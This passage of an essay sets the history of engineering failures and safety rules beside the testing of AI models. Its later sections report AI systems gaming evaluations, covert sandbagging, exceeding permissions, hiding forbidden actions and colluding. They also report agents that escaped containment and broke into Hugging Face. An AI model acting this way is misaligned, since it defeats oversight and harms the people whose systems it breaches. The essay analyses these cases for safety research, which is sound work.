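The stiff steel plate put more load on the fasteners next to it, and a crack started at one of their holes. Investigators from Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch (AIB) found that the crack had been there for about 7,200 flights. When the upper chord broke, the rest of the tail held for a time, but it failed before the next inspection, when someone could have found the break. A survey after the crash found cracks in the same beam on 38 of the 521 aircraft of this model.

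The rules had two weaknesses. They required no fatigue test of a structure its manufacturer declared fail-safe, so nobody had discovered how soon this one would crack. They also didn't ensure that somebody would find a break in the first load path before the second path broke, and a second path is only useful if that happens. The Air Force had learned this from the loss of an F-4 fighter in January 1973. Civil regulators were already discussing a change when the 707 crashed, but they didn't require manufacturers to analyse crack growth and set inspections accordingly until December 1978.

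### Aloha and the limit of validity

Damage tolerance works well for a single crack that grows slowly. But in an old aircraft, many small cracks may form at neighbouring rivets. Each may be too small for an inspector to find, but they can join up and break the structure before the next inspection. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper cabin in flight after fatigue damage along a joint in the skin. Werfelman (2011) traces the campaign against "widespread fatigue damage" to this accident.

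So regulators had to ask at what age inspections stop being enough. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) required evidence from full-scale tests that new designs would not develop widespread cracking within their intended life. One commenter objected that testing an airframe for two lifetimes couldn't "ensure" this, because no test reproduces the construction and history of every aircraft. The FAA agreed but kept the requirement, calling such tests indispensable, though incomplete.

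The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) went further by requiring manufacturers of large airliners to state a "limit of validity", the number of flights or hours up to which their tests and analysis support the maintenance programme. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond that limit unless someone produces the evidence to extend it, so the tested range is in effect a legal limit. The rule came 22 years after the Aloha accident, although the FAA expected it to force only one aircraft into retirement over the following 20 years.

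### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators set a numerical target for an aircraft's systems, such as its controls and electrics. Any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets this target, because a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly a billion hours.

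The figure is usually justified by the past accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft to do no worse, all their system failures together should cause less than one accident per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided this allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours. As with the building codes, the target is based on past experience, though the number of possible failures was only a convenient guess.

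Manufacturers argue that they meet the target by combining the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will happen in the same hour once in

100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion hours

which is ten times better than the target. But if just one in a thousand of those failures has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, the double failure will happen about once in 100 million hours, ten times worse than the target. Most of the argument therefore rests on independence, and engineers try to protect it by, for example, running the two systems' wiring through different parts of the aircraft.

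These estimates can be badly wrong, as the aircraft battery's manufacturer discovered when the battery malfunctioned twice within two weeks. They can also be incomplete. In 2006 the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, was concerned that manufacturers' assessments of critical systems left out certain structural failures and failures in how people and systems interact. It concluded that the assessments should continue throughout an aircraft's life, using what airlines learn in service. The target is still useful because it makes engineers list the possible failures and justify each number, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting figure as an observed one.

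### A bridge disaster every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that major failures of metal bridges had occurred roughly thirty years apart, each in a type of bridge that engineers thought they understood.

| Year | Bridge | Form | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | The beams buckled sideways and twisted |
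| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | The designer allowed for too little wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Parts under compression buckled during construction |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind made the deck oscillate |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Slightly distorted plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker thought that designers had followed accepted methods but introduced "a new type of behaviour" without realising it. A factor that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive as later bridges grew larger or lighter, and engineers had forgotten the reasons for their methods and the limits of those methods. Thirty years is roughly a professional generation, so they suggested that older engineers might be failing to pass on what they knew.

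The engineer and historian Henry Petroski developed this explanation, in which success encourages designers to stretch a form until it fails. In American Scientist (2004), he gives the example of the Dee bridge. The official who approved it in 1846 disliked its type of construction, but more or less admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The official relied on successful practice, as code writers do, but the Dee bridge had the longest span of its type.

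In 1993 Petroski speculated that another bridge might fail dramatically around 2000, probably a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. None did, but two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, swayed so much that the authorities closed them soon after they opened. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had ignored this force. When the bridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Petroski concluded that these footbridges fulfilled his prediction.

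They fit his explanation well, but they don't fulfil the forecast, because neither was the type of bridge forecast and neither collapsed. He also excluded the fatal 2007 collapse of a road bridge in Minneapolis, because it was caused by undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour. The pattern would be hard to disprove with this much freedom to decide which failures count.

The original cases have the same weakness. Five dates chosen at random would rarely be so evenly spaced, but Sibly and Walker noticed the pattern after the fact, in a handful of cases from a much larger collection. They offered it as a point for discussion, not a serious finding. The Tay bridge is also a doubtful example of extending a structural form too far. None of its spans was longer than engineers had built before, and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly constructed and badly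 maintained.

The explanation is more convincing than the timetable. It also fits the Lusaka crash, because Boeing had enlarged a successful tail and relied on tests of the smaller one. Petroski (1995) adds in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that bridge engineers seem to have paid the least attention to past failures when their technology was advancing fastest, between the 1840s and the 1930s.

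Cable-stayed bridges may have escaped failure because engineers responded to small warnings. In the 1990s the cables on several bridges began to vibrate, especially in rain. Those on China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge swung by as much as four feet until engineers fitted dampers. In 2004 Petroski worried that such repairs were making designers confident about movements they still didn't fully understand, and he has since named the cable-stayed bridge as the type most likely to fail around 2030.

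## What written rules leave to judgement and tacit knowledge

An engineer who follows a code still has to judge whether it covers the structure in question, and a worker still has to know how to drive the rivets. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such abilities tacit knowledge, and he later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

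One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright. At speed v and a lean of angle θ, the radius of the turn that balances the lean is

v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't help them stay on.

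Tacit knowledge includes physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and the ability to recognise patterns. People can pick a friend out of a crowd without being able to describe the face well enough for a stranger to find them, and test pilots could tell which aeroplanes handled well when engineers did not yet know what to measure. Engineers also need judgement about when a rule applies. This judgement is the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to check, because an engineer who misapplies a formula still gets an answer.

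### Rivets and lasers

The rivets on early metal aeroplanes had domed heads that stuck out. As aeroplanes got faster in the 1930s, manufacturers began sinking the heads level with the skin to reduce drag. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, a discussion on a forum for people who build their own aircraft, summarises the history told in Walter Vincenti's 1990 book. Hall, Douglas, Northrop, Bell and Curtiss-Wright all worked on flush riveting, with help from the NACA. The sunken part of the head is a cone. Its angle ranged from 78 to 130 degrees in early rivets, and the standard is now 100.

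If the shank of the rivet has diameter d, the head has diameter D and the cone angle is α, the depth of the head is

(D − d) / (2 tan(α/2))

A rivet head 0.225 inches across on a 0.125-inch shank is 0.062 inches deep at a head angle of 78 degrees, 0.042 at 100 and 0.023 at 130. A shallow head fits into thinner skin but has less metal to hold the skin down. Manufacturers could choose an angle by testing joints, then put it on a drawing for anyone to copy.

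Vincenti describes how riveters learned, by driving rivets, to feel how much pressure to apply. Drawings couldn't convey this skill, but it still spread through the industry. Amateurs now do flush riveting routinely, and one was surprised to learn how much trouble it had once caused.

Scientists have similar difficulties. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. Commoncog, a website about expertise, quotes his finding that scientists failed if they used only published papers. They needed contact with somebody who had already built such a laser.

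Part of the trouble was the wire between a capacitor and an electrode, which the circuit diagram showed without specifying that it had to be short. Some teams had kept it short only because of where they happened to mount the capacitor, so they couldn't have warned anyone. Once somebody noticed that the length mattered, it could go into the instructions. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has yet realised it is important. Commoncog says such knowledge can in principle be written down, though researchers may need weeks or months to extract it from an expert.

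Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but can't, or at least haven't, set out in formulae, diagrams or words. His example is a Russian measurement of how well a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which nobody in the West could repeat for about twenty years. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A group from Glasgow repeated the measurement after its members had visited Moscow and a Russian had visited them. Collins suggests that laboratories exchange visits to pass on such knowledge.

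A failure to replicate a result may therefore mean only that the paper left something out. But nobody can find that out without trying to replicate the result, and Navaie's ten alignment papers cited no independent replications.

### The Quebec bridge

Othmar Ammann, who helped investigate the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wrote that structures of unprecedented size raise problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide". He thought engineers must then rely largely on judgement and accept any failures as part of progress. Somebody does have to decide, but an engineer's judgement comes mostly from experience, so it is least reliable in the unprecedented cases where Ammann wanted to rely on it.

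Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St Lawrence near Quebec, was among the most respected bridge engineers in North America. He lengthened its main span from 1,600 feet to 1,800, which would have made it the longest in the world, but the designers kept using the weight they had estimated for the shorter span. By the time anyone worked out the true weight, in 1906, much of the steel was ready. The stresses would be about 7 to 10% higher than planned, and Cooper judged that the bridge could bear them.

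In August 1907, engineers at the site saw that some of the large compression members near the bottom of the bridge were bent. They argued about whether the bends had been there all along. One of them took a train to New York to ask Cooper, who telegraphed the steel company in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. Work continued, and the bridge fell that afternoon, 29 August, killing 75 men.

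A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and by the steel company's designer, Peter Szlapka. It did not consider either man negligent, or ignorant by the standards of their profession. Nobody had tested compression members nearly as large as the bridge's, so the rules Cooper trusted came from much smaller ones. Cooper had also objected when the Canadian government proposed having another engineer check his decisions, and the government gave way.

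The historian Eugene Ferguson thought engineers were losing the ability to notice such things. In *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992), he argued that since the Second World War engineering schools had favoured whatever they could express in mathematics, which has more prestige and is easier to teach. He warned that graduates without visual and practical knowledge would be "dangerously ignorant" of how the real world differs from the mathematical one.

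The men who saw the bent steel at Quebec did have better evidence than the calculations. But Cooper had decades of practice and wasn't the product of an over-mathematical education. He and Szlapka failed to do a routine calculation of the weight. More practical training alone wouldn't have saved the bridge, but an independent reviewer with the power to stop work might have.

### Can a skill be lost?

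Knowledge that exists only in people can disappear with them. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if nuclear weapons design stopped and nobody trained new designers, a country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the documents.

*Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of MacKenzie's essays, reprints the study. Some of its evidence comes from the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. An early plan provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because tasks that had looked simple on paper were not. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Interviewees told them that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train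 fully, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, but gave up.

The designers' judgement depended on tests. In 1958 the United States paused nuclear testing for about three years. Some senior people left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more, without new results to justify it. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. At a meeting in 1993, a Los Alamos veteran worried that after a permanent test ban plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs.

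The claim that the skill could be lost faces good objections. The interviewees belonged to a small elite whose jobs a test ban threatened, so they had reason to call their skill irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and add that a later team would know the task is possible, could draw on skills from civilian industries, and might have easier routes available than the ones past programmes took.

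An experiment in the 1960s also seems to count against them. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, an American laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to produce a credible bomb design from public information. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build anything, and much of the lost skill would be in the building. On balance, the evidence suggests that a long break would make the work slower and more error-prone rather than impossible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

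### Do alignment researchers share a judgement?

The weapons laboratories taught judgement through apprenticeship. Younger designers worked beside older ones, who reviewed their proposals severely, and occasional tests showed who had been right. Alignment researchers can copy the apprenticeship and the severe review, but large language models are too new for anyone to have ten years' experience of aligning them.

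In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers agreed very little at first. After they discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly held opinions, the estimated agreement across 92 pairs was 77%. The best AI model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

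So experienced researchers do share some judgement, at least about the easier comparisons. But discussion can spread one confident person's opinion, so engineers running pilot-rating experiments kept pilots from hearing each other's ratings until they had finished. Agreement can also come from habit rather than judgement. Most bridge engineers in 1938 would have agreed about the design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940.

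*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents averaged only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than the concrete approaches. The low score shows that the agents don't choose as people do, but an agent with better ideas than the field's would also have scored badly.

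### An AI model that chose better experiments

Distinguishing judgement from habit requires comparing people's choices with results, which is difficult because much of the choosing leaves no trace. Vincenti told an interviewer that engineers decide what to try through a "mental winnowing process", which historians can't observe.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures some of this judgement and tacit knowledge with eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data. A person or an AI model described each experiment. A separate AI model, the same one every time, then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor.

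Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

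This is good evidence that an AI system can acquire judgement about experiments without years at an expert's side. But nobody can write down how Opus 5.5 chooses experiments, any more than a cyclist can write down how to balance. Its developer can, however, copy the skill exactly, whereas a designer's skill may be lost when the designer retires.

The result also covers only part of research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and provided a quick, reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method from an earlier model on four problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Alignment researchers seldom have a score they can trust. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

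The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Measuring the variation first shows valuable judgement, but the practice can be described in one sentence, so a developer could add it to the model's instructions.

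Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Assuming that each score would match the last gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because of random variation, even a perfect forecaster couldn't have got below about 0.21. The best models' average error was roughly halfway between the two. Alignment researchers could take the same kind of test by writing down what they expect from each experiment. If their forecasts are no better than assuming the last result will repeat, they are relying on habit, however senior they are.

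People who leave the choice of experiments to AI models will get less of this practice. They may then grow more confident in the machine without getting better at checking it, as the weapons designers did after 1958.

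## Do tests of AI models predict how they behave in use?

OpenAI has forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real conversations. The forecasts were good at identifying which kinds of misbehaviour would become much more or less common, but overall they did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the last one.

### Twenty forecasts

Most safety tests can't predict how often a model will fail with ordinary users, because they use unusually hard questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, explains that the company built many of its tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly. The scores are still useful for comparing models.

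In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another AI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader assessed the new model's real conversations to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

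For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where OpenAI's hard questions also gave a prediction. The hard questions were right in 7 of the 13, about what chance would produce.

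The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster who predicted no change would probably get a high correlation too.

Predicting no change from the previous model was hard to beat, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories and the simulation had errors of its own. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 that didn't. It was therefore better for the behaviours that changed, which are the ones developers mostly need warning about.

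Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a kind of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They expected GPT-5.4 to cheat this way 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, they changed one part of the procedure at a time. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the test conditions. Most of the large errors came from there, probably because the simulated tools didn't behave like real ones. With perfect test conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

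That is encouraging, because engineers can improve test conditions, as the NACA did when it replaced a turbulent wind tunnel with a smoother one. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were often wrong by a factor of two or more, whereas Durand's propeller tests were already within 10% of the flight results. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues got promising results from simulating an agent's tools, but agents remain the harder case, and they can do more damage than a chatbot.

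### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour?

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI did this because models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Most of Anthropic's constitution likewise explains the values the company wants its models to have, and it sets firm prohibitions for only a few extreme cases.

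Neither document states how often a model may fail. To make the documents checkable, companies write instructions for graders, which are usually AI models too. The resulting requirements can be compared with Robert Gilruth's requirements for aircraft, which worked because he had judges who mostly agreed, tasks he could repeat and a variety of aeroplanes.

AI graders cost little and don't get tired, but the grader in the forecasting study, GPT-5 Thinking, came from the same family as the models it judged and may have shared their blind spots. Because it graded both the simulated and the real replies, a mistake it made every time would not have shown up as a forecasting error. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict the grader's verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are right.

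Judges also need guidance on close calls. Gilruth's limits marked the boundary between aeroplanes that pilots liked and ones they didn't. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't show a model or a grader what to do when the considerations conflict.

The tasks are not very repeatable either. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions keep changing, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. It updated some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after publishing GPT-6 Astra's results. Changing the tests is reasonable, since a test that every model passes is no longer much use. But the NACA could build up comparable data because a pound of pull on a control stick meant the same thing in 1937 as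 in 1941.

The weakest point is the lack of variety among the models, since Williams and colleagues had several versions of one company's model, whereas Gilruth had sixteen aeroplanes of various types. A method that forecasts those versions well may do worse on a model with different training.

### Changing one thing in training

A developer with good design data could look up how a change in training would affect a model's behaviour. Researchers have a few such results, which they obtained by parameter variation, the method Durand used.

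One of the best is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues on what they called "emergent misalignment". They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should rule over people, while the original model gave none.

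The researchers then varied the examples. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change, which seems to have come from training on examples where the assistant harmed someone who trusted it.

The effect was much weaker in the smaller GPT-4o mini and stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. Developers can learn from this what kind of training data to avoid, but they can't calculate how much harm the same data would do to the next model. Anthropic also changed one factor when it removed training data that made a model more aware of being tested, as Jan Leike described, but it did so in only one model. Alignment researchers have only a few striking comparisons, and they lack a rule like the one Durand and Lesley had for applying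 the results from 48 propellers to other sizes.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is one way a test can differ from use.

OpenAI measures a related behavior, which it calls "metagaming", in the reasoning that its models write before they answer. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". In one test that tempted models to break the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed in nearly every run. A model that reasons about its graders may still behave well for good reasons, but its passing the test is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

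Williams and colleagues found that models in their simulation showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Developers could compare any test with real conversations in the same way. If a model shows these signs much more often in the test than in use, the test conditions are unrealistic in a way that may affect the results.

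OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* system card reports a result that needs this kind of check. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is probably real, because Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

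Counting written signs of awareness also misses whatever a model doesn't write down. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A fall in the count could mean that the model notices fewer tests or that it mentions them less. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's evidence for this comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so the evidence shows what Astra can do when instructed, but not how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

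### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a model passes every one of 3,000 tests. If its true chance of failing each time is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to 0.0497. A model that failed more than once in a thousand trials on average would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of no failures in 3,000 trials. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n after n trials without a failure.

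A failure rate of 0.1% is not very low for a popular product, because a million conversations a day would produce a thousand failures. A tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to support the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten situations and rewords each of them 300 times, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 26%. Any such limit on the failure rate also applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. Three thousand chatbot conversations without a failure don't measure how the same model would behave if it ran a business for a month, and no number of trials in old conditions addresses Steven Byrnes's worry about new ones. If the model recognised every test, none of the trials show how it behaves when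 it thinks nobody is checking.

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a general limit of this sort for software. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about how often a program fails, and it runs for a time t without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is then

t / (t + s)

If a year without failure is the only evidence, the chance of a second such year is one half, and the chance of ten more is one in eleven. Much more confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works or how its makers built it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify the extreme reliability figures people wanted for critical software. The problem is worse for AI models because, as Navaie points out, a capable model can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so testers can't sample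 all of its uses.

### Checking by outsiders

Navaie found no independent checks in ten alignment papers, but by the same arithmetic the true rate could still be as high as about 28%. (Navaie's formula differs slightly from the one above, which gives 26%.) Such checks are evidently uncommon, but ten papers are too few to show that they are almost unknown.

The ten papers did better at admitting their limitations than on some other measures. Only four reported worst-case results or results under deliberate attack, and only one met Navaie's standard for transparency. A full study of at least 30 papers, with a second person coding them, is under way.

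Outside checks would help because OpenAI's staff made the forecasts, ran the grader and measured the outcome, using conversations that outsiders can't see. When they repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the forecasts were weaker but still informative. An outside group could therefore run a rougher version of the same test on several companies' models, which would also supply some of the missing variety.

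### Should perplexity set the limit?

AI companies also disagree about which measure they should use to decide when to slow down. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigns the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

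OpenAI measures this on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

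The measure can give early warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

But it can also miss progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement in that time came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

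This was also the main objection from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his own company's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed shared measures, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. He compared it with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain that such an index gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, much as chess ratings work for players and puzzles. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures from Kaplan's article:

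| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models, but o1 and o3 were more capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before either of them. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

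Companies could cheat as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would slow development and people could improve it later.

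Kaplan has the stronger argument about measuring capability, but neither loss nor the index measures alignment. Two models with the same scores on both could differ greatly in honesty. Perplexity is still a better measure than the phugoid oscillation in aircraft, which pilots hardly noticed, because it tracks an important part of a model's ability. Pachocki's milestone for understanding and monitoring is the requirement that bears on safety, but a limit can't be effective until somebody turns that milestone into a condition an inspector could check.

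### Catching misbehaviour without a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

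A complete explanation had proved difficult, and more urgent work had come up. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic's staff also have to investigate real misbehaviour, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and their findings often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. There has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than on a complete explanation. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

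Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. People who want a theory first could reasonably worry about this, because two of the groups best placed to supply one have moved most of their effort elsewhere. But Lindsey's team still studies how models generalise, the part of the theory Byrnes most needs.

The liquid coating that Walter Vincenti's team used at Ames is a good precedent for this change. It showed where the air was turbulent without explaining turbulence. Vincenti could trust it because he knew turbulent air dries a surface faster. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool that translates a model's thoughts. They can test the tool by training a model to have a secret aim and checking whether the tool finds it, but a tool that finds planted aims may still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

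## Can AI developers learn from failures in time?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The investigation that followed is probably the closest equivalent AI has had to the Comet inquiry.

### Ten weeks before the alarm

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI meant to keep most of their agents apart from one another and off the internet, but it let them install software through a shared service. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a note asking whether others had found a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages there too, and by 26 May some had found a way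 onto the internet.

One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't realise that the agents had a message board, or what it meant.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Security staff fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents broke out again two days after the clean-up. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers. The company's monitoring raised an alarm that day, 68 days after the first note. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in.

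OpenAI had software that checks agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. Staff later estimated that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because it is the company's own and because OpenAI had by then improved some of its monitoring using what it knew about the incident.

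### What three outsiders could find out

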